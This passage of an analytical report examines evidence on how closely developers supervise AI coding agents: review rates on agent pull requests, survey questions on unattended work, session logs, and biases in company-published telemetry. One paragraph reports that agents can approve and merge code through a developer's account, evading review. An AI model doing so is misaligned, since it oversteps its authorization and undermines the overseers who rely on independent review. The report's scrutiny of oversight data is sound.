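The results vary widely by tool. In the manual inspection, reviewers gave feedback that led to changes or added commits in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 25 of 107 from Devin and 1 of 167 from Codex. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of Claude Code, found that 45.1% of merged pull requests needed revisions. One likely reason Codex's figure is so much lower than Copilot's is that Codex users can correct the work before they open a pull request, while Copilot's agent opens one early and takes corrections there. If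 so, the pull request data in these studies leaves out much of the checking of Codex's work.

### More review, but often by the person who launched the agent

The best evidence on change over time suggests that review has increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the rate for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%. Unreviewed merges were concentrated in a minority of projects, since the median project's no-review rate was close to zero in every month.

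Changes in the mix of tools may have caused part of the fall. If projects moved from Codex to Copilot, for example, more review would become visible even if nobody read more code. The study also identifies agents by traces such as branch names and account names, so code that an agent wrote under a developer's name can be counted in the human group.

"Human review" in this trend includes comments by the person who launched the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also broke reviews down by who took part. The table gives averages for the whole period that weight every project equally, which is why the no-review figure for agents is well above 12%.

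| Humans who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Ag
ents' pull requests get independent review more or less often than human ones, depending on how one classifies the person who launched the agent. If the agent is the author, that person's review counts as independent, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human pull requests. If the agent is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. The higher figure is the relevant one for whether anyone reviewed the agent's code, and the lower one for whether anyone besides the person who launched the agent did.

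Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, found an even larger role for single reviewers. In 78.9% of agent pull requests from May to July 2025, one person both reviewed the work and committed code. Adding cases with one reviewer and no human commits brings the total to 88.7%. This is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding that 61% had no recorded review, because both studies draw on the same collection of pull requests. Raida and Hou also count merging or closing a pull request as participation, so some of their reviewers may have only clicked "merge".

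Account records nearly always show a person authorizing the merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools. With the most independent tools, agents started at least 96% of pull requests but authorized fewer than 0.1% of merges. Account names are imperfect evidence of who authorized a merge, though, because agents can approve and merge code through a developer's account, as *Who Approved This?* (2026) documents at a financial technology startup.

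Agents with their own accounts can face stricter checks than people do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed in five repositories, where almost all the agent work came from Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. But only 12% of the agents' unapproved pull requests merged, compared with 61% of the humans', mostly because human authors merged their own. The share of merged pull requests that lacked outside approval was therefore about half as high for agents:

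Agents: 0.65 × 0.12 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 19%

Humans: 0.47 × 0.61 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 36%

Whether a project accepts a change can depend more on the account that submits it than on the code. In the crewAI project, the same deletion merged when a human submitted it but stalled when a bot did. An agent that works through a developer's account could avoid this obstacle.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

People may review more code without reviewing it carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who reviewed them repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same repositories over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

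Agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested this by separating a reviewer's experience from the calendar date. Experience still predicted approval, while the date made almost no difference, which counts against better models as the main cause. However, only 65% of reviewers showed the pattern, and the study did not find the predicted shift to lower-effort comments. Experienced reviewers may instead have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case the work they approve is better.

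This habituation is compatible with what Agarwal and colleagues found, although they describe it as the opposite. A project can start reviewing every agent pull request while each reviewer spends less effort on each successive one.

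## Developer surveys and independently collected sessions

Surveys can cover supervision that usage logs don't record. In April 2026, 60% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey said they never or rarely let agents complete tasks without intervening. But no major developer survey appears to have included the same question about unattended work in both 2025 and 2026. Surveys therefore roughly indicate how closely people thought they supervised agents in 2026, but not whether they supervised them less closely than in 2025.

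### How often developers let agents work alone

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, reported the April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in *Agents on a leash* (2026). One question was "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" Each answer had a one-word label and a description, which the table paraphrases.

| Answer | Share | Description |
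|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | Reviews all output before the agent changes or opens any file |
| Rarely | 24% | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent frequently |
| Sometimes | 19% | Lets agents work alone on simple tasks, but often halts complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Lets agents work alone on all kinds of task, but monitors them closely |
| Mostly | 6% | Lets agents work for long periods on all kinds of task without intervening |

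The scale mixes several kinds of supervision. A developer who turns off every permission prompt but follows each step on the screen fits "Often". One who gives an agent small jobs and leaves while it works fits "Sometimes", although the second developer sees much less of what the agent does.

The most cautious answer, "Never", is also hard to take literally. Claude Code, one of the most popular agents in the survey, reads project files without asking even in Manual mode, so its users can hardly review every action in advance. Some people probably chose "Never" because it came closest to how careful they felt.

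Stack Overflow writes that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved changes. That figure seems to be the sum of "Never" and "Rarely", but only "Never" describes a review before any change. The post also gives 63% as the share who rarely or never let agents run on autopilot, three points above the sum of those two answers.

The 21% who answered "Often" or "Mostly" is a share of people, so it is not directly comparable to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June. Some people who use bypass mode for small jobs would have answered "Sometimes", and so are not counted in the 21%.

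### Questions asked in both years

Stack Overflow asked "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" in its 2025 Developer Survey and again in April 2026.

| Answer | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, daily | 14% | 37% |
| Yes, weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Yes, monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| No, but I plan to | 17% | 4% |
| No, I use other AI tools | 37% | 16% |
| No, and I use no other AI tools | 14% | 21% |

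Total agent use rose from 31% to 59%, and most of the growth was in daily use. The share of people who use no AI at all (last row) also rose by half in a year when AI tools were spreading quickly, which suggests that the small April survey reached a different mix of people from the annual one. This difference probably didn't create the rise in agent use, because agent use still rises from 36% to 75% when people who use no AI are excluded.

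Some of the rise may come from a change in what people call an agent. A respondent who ticked "other AI tools" for a coding assistant in 2025 might tick "agents" for the same product a year later, after its maker added an agent mode or started advertising it as an agent.

According to Our World in Data, Stack Overflow's annual survey also changed its broader question about AI use. Until 2025, the question was whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026, it was about using AI tools or agents "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could therefore answer no in 2025 and yes in 2026 without doing anything differently.

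Stack Overflow also reports a dramatic rise in trust. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the answer options differed between the two years, and in 2026 most of them attached a condition to trust:

| How far respondents trust AI output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
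| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that express any trust, even if only for low-risk tasks, so the rise from 31% is weak evidence that developers trust AI more. The 2026 answers are more useful on their own. Nearly half of the 14,304 people who answered said their trust depends on being able to check the output easily, although the question didn't cover how often they check it.

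People also seem to use AI most where they can best judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in production.

### How much code agents write

For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Respondents estimated what percentages of the code they had produced for work in the previous month were "fully generated by AI agents", written with some AI assistance, and written without any.

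On average, the developers attributed 47% of their code to agents, 38% to themselves with AI assistance and 27% to themselves alone. About 22% of them said agents generated more than 80% of their code.

The three averages add up to 112%, partly because people chose bands such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the midpoint of each. If the averages are scaled to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. JetBrains removed clearly impossible answers, but it kept developers who chose 81–99% for agents and 41–60% for assisted code, which add up to at least 122%.

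The JetBrains sample is better balanced than those of most developer surveys. It had quotas by region, and the results were weighted by factors including employment, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. The regional quotas matter because 32–35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea said agents generated over 80% of their code, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK.

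JetBrains published no 2025 figure for comparison, but another survey, State of Web Dev AI, did. Web developers in that survey said AI generated an average of 56% of their code in 2026, up from about 28% in 2025, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post about the results. It is unclear whether both editions worded the question the same way. The 56% may also include code that a person wrote with AI suggestions, which JetBrains counts separately.

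Neither survey measures supervision. A developer whose agent writes all their code would give the same answer whether they read every line or none. In 2025, DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, asked a similarly broad question, "how much have you relied on AI at work?" (*Survey Questions*), with answers from "Not at all" to "A great deal". Someone could answer "A great deal" and still check all of an agent's work.

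### "Fully delegate" at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its own staff a question more closely related to supervision: what percentage of their work they "could currently fully delegate to Claude". Of the 132 engineers and researchers who answered, more than half chose the lowest band, 0–20%. Yet in the company's internal transcripts, the average longest chain of actions had more than doubled over the previous six months, to 21.2.

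Both results can be true, because an agent can work alone for a long time on something that a person then checks carefully. If Claude takes 21 actions to build a feature and an engineer then spends an hour reading and correcting the code, the log will contain a long chain of actions, but few engineers would call the task fully delegated. Respondents explained their answers by saying that they worked back and forth with Claude and validated its output. Anthropic notes that some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification, and others to mean light oversight.

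The two measures also cover different amounts of work. The survey question asked about all of a person's work, whereas the telemetry covers only what people did in Claude Code. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work. Someone at that average could fully delegate a third of their Claude-assisted work and still choose the lowest band:

0.20 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 34%

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had no separate answer for zero, so people who would delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who would delegate a fifth of their work. The question was also about what staff *could* delegate, which may be more than they do. One engineer told Anthropic's interviewers that the more excited they are about a task, the less likely they are to use Claude for it.

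The survey cannot show whether delegation increased. Staff recalled how much they used AI 12 months earlier and how it affected their productivity, but they estimated delegation only for the present and for 12 months ahead. Anthropic nevertheless says its usage data "corroborate the survey data" in showing that Claude needs less oversight. The interviews, unlike the survey answers, offer some support for this, since many people described giving Claude more complex work over time.

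The way Anthropic recruited staff to take part may also have affected the results. Posts in internal Slack channels brought in 68 responses. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. The interviews covered the first 53 people to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to respond.

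The questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, and Anthropic warns that the lack of anonymity may have led staff to exaggerate the benefits of its product. If it did, they could delegate even less work than they reported. But engineers may also want their employer to think they check their work carefully, which would lead them to understate how much they can delegate. Because it had names, Anthropic could in principle have compared each person's answers with that person's logs, but it published only separate results for the survey and the telemetry.

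Interviews by Atlassian, which sells project management software, suggest that heavy users of agents still want to check the code. In early 2026, the company interviewed engineers who use agents for the vast majority of their implementation work. One said of AI-written code that "it has my name on it" and wanted to look at it before it was pushed to the shared codebase. Most said they might later trust agents to coordinate work autonomously, in narrow contexts and with strong guardrails. Atlassian describes the sample as small and not statistically representative.

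### Corrections in open-source sessions

Session logs collected by outside researchers record what developers typed, so they don't depend on memory. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University assembled a dataset of sessions from 589 users and 707 public repositories. The users had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits.

Baumann and colleagues found that, in this group, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The rates of interruption and pushback stayed about the same, which is evidence against the idea that people stop supervising once agents write nearly all the code.

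However, the group changed between the April and September releases of the data. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. New contributors could account for part of the rise in agent-written code, and if they correct agents often, they could also hide a decline in corrections among earlier contributors.

The 46% estimate for pushback is rough. The researchers used a language model to label whether each prompt was pushback, and its labels matched human ones for 79 of the 100 prompts they checked. If the model made errors at the same rate across all prompts and every error was a false alarm, the true rate would be about 25%, which is still more than five times the rate of interruptions.

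Some pushback also has little to do with checking the agent's work, because the definition includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". And a developer who reads all of the agent's code and finds nothing wrong is not counted as pushing back.

Deleted code also suggests that people check agents' work. Before committing, users removed about 30% of the lines that agents wrote, and about 27% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Users were not accepting everything, though they may have deleted code without reading it closely. The share of rejected code may be higher, because the dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work.

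Users also seem to interrupt more often at important moments. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was presenting a finished plan, which accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of these interruptions may be refusals, since Claude Code asks for approval at that point, but either way users stepped in just before the agent began to change files. Users may therefore pay much closer attention to the most important decisions than a low average interruption rate suggests.

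### Human time and parallel sessions at METR

METR's transcript analysis shows that agents can do a large amount of work with little typing from users. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. METR wanted to estimate how much time the agents saved, which required estimating how long people had spent working with them.

METR measured human time by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed in several sessions, so running agents in parallel doesn't inflate the total.

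This method can miss a lot of supervision. If a developer sends a message at 10:05, silently follows the agent's work and sends the next message at 10:35, ten-minute windows starting on the hour count 20 minutes of supervision and miss another 20. The method can also overcount, because it counts ten minutes of supervision when a developer types one short message and leaves.

METR had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing that estimate by the human time gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because people use agents for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. The figures are also a poor measure of unattended work, because the method doesn't count time a developer spends silently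 watching an agent, which raises the estimate of time saved.

One of the seven employees averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once whenever any were active, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That employee also had the highest estimated time savings. METR suspects that running agents in parallel contributed, but it cannot establish the cause, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. Seven people at an organization that studies AI are too few to show how common running agents in parallel is.

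### Errors of memory, wording and selection

Developers can be wrong about their own work even shortly after doing it. In a METR trial from 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about current agents. The misjudgment is more relevant here because most surveys depend on similar estimates.

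METR's later evidence is less clear. For the 2026 transcript analysis, it asked several staff at the end of the workday or early the next day how much faster Claude Code had made them. They all gave lower estimates than METR calculated from the transcripts. METR takes this as a sign that its own method overestimates the speedup, so the comparison doesn't show that developers have started to underestimate their gains. METR also says that trials like the one in 2025 are becoming more expensive because developers now give up more by working without AI.

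Neither METR study tested whether developers misjudge their supervision, which is different from misjudging their speed. But supervision may be at least as hard to recall. A developer who approved 40 commands in a day is unlikely to remember how many they read. People probably also overstate how carefully they check, because careful checking is the more respectable answer.

Longer recall periods make errors more likely. JetBrains asked about the previous month and DORA about the previous three months, while Anthropic asked staff how they had worked a year earlier. Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work in August 2025 and recalled using it in 28% a year before. Anthropic cautions that memory may have distorted the earlier figure.

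The word "agent" is also ambiguous. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, GitHub Copilot was the second most popular agent, at 59%. Copilot can carry out whole tasks or just suggest the next few lines of code, so respondents who say they use it as an agent may work in very different ways.

People also choose whether to take part in these surveys, and their reasons may be related to their answers. The organizers of State of Web Dev AI, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, acknowledge that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it and care about it. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, recruited its more than 1,100 respondents partly from its own user community, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*. People who check code carefully are probably overrepresented in that community, which may bias the answers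 about verification in the opposite direction. JetBrains weights its results to reduce this kind of bias, but acknowledges in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its own users may still have been more likely to respond.

A survey with a constant bias could still show a trend, but AI may be changing who responds. Frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and in 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. If the developers who rely most on agents have cut their visits the most, each new survey will include fewer of them and increasingly understate how much developers delegate.

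## Who is counted, and who publishes the counts

Usage logs include people who wouldn't answer a survey, but averages drawn from them still depend on who is using the product. Coding agents gained users so quickly in 2026 that an average for June covers largely different people from an average for January. Most of the published averages come from companies that sell the agents, and outsiders have had few chances to check them.

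### How new users change an average

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in who is in the group, not in what anyone does. New users can lower Claude Code's overall auto-approval rate in this way. They can even hide a real increase, as in this invented example:

| Situation | New users' share of sessions | New users auto-approve | Experienced users auto-approve | Overall rate |
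|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| More new users | 75% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| More new users, and both groups approve less by hand | 75% | 22% | 42% | 27% |

In the last row, both groups give the agent more freedom than they did at the start, yet the overall rate is three points lower. Each group's rate would have to rise by five points to keep the overall rate at 30%. The overall rate is still the right number for estimating how many sessions run without approval, but it is a poor measure of whether developers are becoming more trusting.

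New users can also lower the figure for the longest turns. Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, around the time the 99.9th percentile of turn length slipped from its peak of over 45 minutes. Suppose users produce a million turns a week, 1,000 of them above the 99.9th percentile. If new users add another million turns, all short, the cutoff drops to the 2,000th-longest turn, which used to be the 99.8th percentile.

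The size of the drop depends on how much longer the very longest turns are than the rest. In data from Jellyfish Research, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94. If Claude Code's turns as a whole have a similarly shaped tail, and it follows a power law, the figure would fall from 45 minutes to about 31:

45 × (27 ÷ 94)^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 31 minutes

User growth alone could therefore explain the dip. Anthropic also puts the figure at about 42 minutes, so the real drop seems to have been smaller, probably because newcomers sent fewer prompts than established users or had some long turns of their own.

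By the same reasoning, if beginners already made up most of Claude Code's new users in the autumn, established users' longest turns may have grown by more than the published figure.

Measured autonomy can rise even as more casual users join. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers its chat product, Claude.ai, where rising sign-ups brought in more casual users around February. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and the average task became slightly simpler, but users gave the AI more autonomy by Anthropic's measure. This may be because people asking for something simple, such as a sports score, have little reason to steer the answer.

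Codex's user base has changed even more. Johnston and colleagues report that its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. So at least four in five of the users at the start of June were not active at the start of January.

The share of personal-plan users who sent at least one eight-hour request rose steeply between December and May, but the figures for the two months probably cover mostly different people. New users would lower the share if they tried a few small tasks and raise it if they asked for a complete app or a long report. Separate figures for people who were already using Codex in December would show whether their requests got bigger.

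### The users who stay

Comparing users by experience keeps beginners and veterans apart, but it creates another problem. The people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who didn't give up. In this invented example, 1,000 people start using an agent and none of them ever changes their habits:

| Type of user | Sessions they auto-approve | Number who start | Number who reach 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
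| Hands-off | 60% | 200 | 120 |
| Cautious | 10% | 800 | 80 |
| Everyone | – | 1,000 (average 20%) | 200 (average 40%) |

The average doubles from 20% to 40%, as in Anthropic's data, even though no user has learned to trust the agent. Most real users probably change somewhat, so the rise in Anthropic's data likely reflects both users learning to trust the agent and changes in which users are counted, in unknown proportions.

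Anthropic acknowledges that its Claude.ai data has this bias because it cannot observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since left. It found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap fell to about three points when it compared conversations about the same narrow task, and was four points when it also adjusted for model, use case and country. These adjustments account for differences in what people ask for, but not for the absence of people who left, perhaps because Claude kept failing them.

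Long-standing Claude.ai users were also less likely to hand over a task outright and more likely to refine the work with Claude, whereas experienced Claude Code users gave fewer approvals.

If the people who later reached 750 sessions in Claude Code were already auto-approving 40% of their first 50 sessions, the rise in auto-approval with experience would come from selection, whereas a starting rate near 20% would mean they had changed. Testing this would require data on people who joined at different times, because users who joined together gain experience while the product changes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of experience from those of product changes.

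Drop-out can also distort growth figures. Johnston and colleagues chart the number of developers and non-developers using Codex since August 2025, but they classify each person by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who wrote code in August 2025 but mostly drafted memos in that 30-day period counts as a non-developer throughout. People who quit before mid-May made no requests in that period, and if the chart omits them, it understates the number of early users and overstates growth.

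### A few heavy users

If the most engaged 10% of Cursor's users consumed exactly two-thirds of all tokens, slightly more than Hollick reports, the average heavy user would consume 18 times as many tokens as the average other user. The overall mean would be 2.7 times the mean for the other 90%, so it would describe neither group well. If heavy users doubled their consumption and nobody else changed theirs, the overall mean would rise by 67%.

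Other measures of Cursor use are similarly uneven. Cursor's *CFO Council*, a post for finance chiefs, describes spending, token use and AI-generated code as more unequally distributed than income in any country. Gergely Orosz reports that the top 1% of users generate around 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code a week, about 45 times as many as the median user.

Tool calls are also spread unevenly across sessions. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median session had 25 tool calls, about a quarter of the mean. If Cursor's sessions are equally skewed, its mean of 145 corresponds to a median of about 36.

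### Missing people and missing work

The lack of data on scripted runs is the most important gap in the data on unattended work. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it excluded is a "substantial share of activity". If developers move their most reliable unattended jobs from interactive sessions into scripts, those jobs disappear from the published figures. The figures could then show shorter turns and more frequent interventions even as agents do more work alone.

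Each company also sees only how people use its own products. Of the 43 developers in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so at least 16 used both. If some of them gave delicate work to one agent and background jobs to the other, Anthropic and OpenAI would see very different behavior from the same people.

Independent datasets also have gaps. The dataset used by Baumann and colleagues misses sessions that developers abandoned. They had a language model rate the success of each session in the dataset from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculated that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

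Results from a small public dataset can also change a lot as more people contribute. In the first release of this dataset, Baumann and colleagues reported that 44% of agent-written code survived into commits. In the later, larger release, the figure was 59%.

### AI company staff as an early guide

Staff at AI companies use agents far more than their customers do. Johnston and colleagues report that on 11 June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for users on business plans and 16.5% for those on personal plans. Almost all active OpenAI staff used Codex each week, while fewer than 1% of active personal users had used it in the previous 28 days.

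Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's staff may show what use will look like once few obstacles to adoption remain. Hollick similarly suggests that Cursor's most engaged users may show early how others will work. This is plausible for habits that depend mainly on better models or on knowing what the tools can do, since staff are among the first to have both.

But some differences between OpenAI's staff and its customers may never disappear. Many of the staff work on the systems they use. Customers who pay for every token, unlike those staff, may never find it worthwhile to keep five agents running.

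Later adopters may also want different things. Anthropic found that the Claude.ai requests with the most long-standing users included AI research, git operations and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. If coding agents attract a similar range of people, the average user could become less like an AI researcher over time.

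Johnston and colleagues measured staff and customers in the same way, but their runtime comparison covers only about two months. The same comparison over several years would show whether customers reach the staff's earlier levels.

### What the companies choose to publish

A company that sells agents can choose which measure to publish and which period to cover. Anthropic's February report leads with the near-doubling of the longest turns, while the stable median and the decline after mid-January appear further down. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that the focus on the extreme tail "seems like data mining". This criticism is harsh, since Anthropic explains why it chose the tail and includes the decline in its chart, but the headline describes a small and unusual part of the data.

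Anthropic also has an interest in how regulators interpret its results. It uses the results to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, a rule that would make Claude Code much less convenient. Its argument may be right, but it rests partly on interpreting experienced users' interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and there are other possible explanations.

Cursor uses its figures more directly to sell its product. In *CFO Council*, Cursor reports that the cost of an agent request varies nearly ninefold between model families, and argues that companies benefit from access to several models, which Cursor provides. Orosz notes that Cursor also has an incentive to make its own Composer model look cheap. When he asked why the cost comparison left out Google's Gemini models, Cursor said very few of its users chose them.

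Some of Cursor's charts show changes relative to the first week of January 2026 instead of absolute values. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from that week and that the size of the median pull request more than doubled. Readers cannot tell whether a developer went from 10 edits a week to 30 or from 100 to 300. That week may also have been unusually quiet because of the holidays.

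When companies publish charts without the underlying data, people may also read different values from them. The Latent Space newsletter reported that auto-approval in Claude Code rises to more than 50% of sessions as users gain experience, while Anthropic wrote "over 40%".

Still, the companies have published results that do little to help sales. OpenAI reported that its agents finished only a quarter of tasks in one category without help, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic also gave many of the reasons not to read too much into its figures, including that its user base doubled and that faster models affect turn length.

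### Labels from the companies' own models

Turn lengths and tool call counts come directly from usage logs. Success rates, task difficulty, users' expertise and the size of requests depend on a language model's judgment, and the model usually belongs to the company that publishes the result.

Some labels can easily be checked against logs, which recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic labeled as creating or modifying code. There is no such record for harder judgments, such as who made the decisions in a session. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", but that could mean anything over half, and two models can make the same mistake. It also says Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a definitive check.

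At least one known error makes agents look better supervised than they are. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of actions by agents that customers build on its models. When its researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat such estimates as upper bounds. However, Claude could also miss a person who reviews the work later in another program.

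Anthropic's percentages for why users interrupted Claude, such as the 32% for missing context or corrections, need similar caution because they are approximate. Claude described why users had interrupted it, and Anthropic grouped similar descriptions together. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that this kind of grouping gives different results each time it is run on the same data, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

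Independent researchers have the same difficulty. METR used a model to estimate task times in its staff transcripts. It checked the model against only 34 known answers, and cautions that the model may be less accurate on other tasks.

### Outside checks

No outside group appears to have audited the companies' figures on turn length, approvals or interruptions. The closest attempt is a pilot that Anthropic ran in spring 2026, in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that it believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

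Only METR's study covered Claude Code, and it measured how much time the agent saves, not how much people supervise it. Early results suggest newer models save more time than older ones, but METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic described the pilot in August.

The researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, dangerous information, company secrets and accuracy. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, ran the analysis itself and gave the researchers only aggregated results. It removed or redacted 1.8% of the categories in METR's results, which accounted for about 3% of the conversations. Imperial College London audited the shared data for privacy but not for accuracy.

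METR's sample had about 250,000 conversations, all from people on consumer plans who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It excluded team, enterprise and API customers, so the findings may not apply well to professional teams. Each of the three studies drew a separate random sample, so researchers could not follow the same users over time.

An outside group could still use the pilot's method to check some of the autonomy figures. Researchers can ask for simple counts that don't rely on Claude's judgment, such as the number of human messages in a conversation, and could use them to test whether people are sending fewer messages per session.

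Public datasets are currently the best check on what the companies report. They broadly support Anthropic's figure for the typical turn, but they cannot confirm that the longest turns doubled.

Zhu and colleagues released timestamps and a pseudonym for each user, so anyone can track how each developer's turns change from month to month. The project's public pool, SyFI TraceLab, has grown to 8,058 sessions, but they come from only 52 people.

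## Product changes, better models or more trust as explanations

An agent can run longer because its model improved, its maker changed the product, or its user trusts it more. Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain why Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in late 2025, because the length rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out. This is plausible, but the smooth rise is weak evidence for it and is no reason to favor trust over product changes as the other cause.

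### The argument from smooth growth

The argument has four steps:

1. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose steadily from late September 2025 to early January 2026, including across model releases.
2. If model capability alone determined how long agents ran, the line would jump at each release.
3. Other causes were therefore at work. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool, that they gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved.
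4. Existing models can therefore handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

Anthropic concludes that the growth isn't "purely" a result of better models, so better models could still have caused most of it. It also calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy and says it can measure only the net result of the causes, not each one separately.

Few model releases could have caused a jump in the line. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just as the series began, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in October. Opus 4.5, in late November, was the only top model released well inside the period.

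For a release to produce a jump, people would also have to switch to the new model quickly. In this invented example, the 99.9th percentile stays at 25 minutes for turns on an old model and 45 minutes for turns on a new one, and only the share of turns on each model changes.

| Share of turns on the new model | 99.9th percentile of all turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 min |
| 25% | 31 min |
| 50% | 36 min |
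| 75% | 41 min |
| 100% | 45 min |

The calculation assumes that very long turns become rarer with length at the rate seen in Jellyfish's data. If users switched to the better model at an even pace over three months, the line would climb almost straight from 25 to 45 minutes, much as Anthropic's did, even though the model caused the entire rise.

Anthropic's seven-day average also smooths the line, but much less. A sudden jump from 25 to 45 minutes would appear as a climb of about three minutes a day for a week. On a chart covering several months, that would still look like a step.

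Jellyfish Research did find that run lengths on Opus 4.7 spiked during early adoption before settling within the older model's range. This gives some support to Anthropic's assumption that releases show up in the data. But Jellyfish plotted each model separately, whereas Anthropic combined them, and a spike among the first users of a new model could disappear in a combined line. The Latent Space newsletter saw a rebound in Anthropic's own chart after the release of Opus 4.6, which would also fit an effect of capability, but the chart ends too soon afterwards to tell.

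Capability and trust are hard to separate. If someone leaves an agent alone for longer because a new model makes fewer mistakes, both contribute to the longer turn. This kind of growth would be gradual, because trust takes time to build, and it would fade if models stopped improving.

Product changes could produce a smooth rise as easily as trust could. Anthropic says the efficiency of Claude Code "improves daily", and many small updates would add up to an increase without a visible jump.

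The fourth step also depends on which other cause produced the growth. If users came to trust the same models more, those models could already have run for 45 minutes in September if users had let them. If product updates caused the growth, the September version of Claude Code might have failed at the same jobs.

### The comparison behind "deployment overhang"

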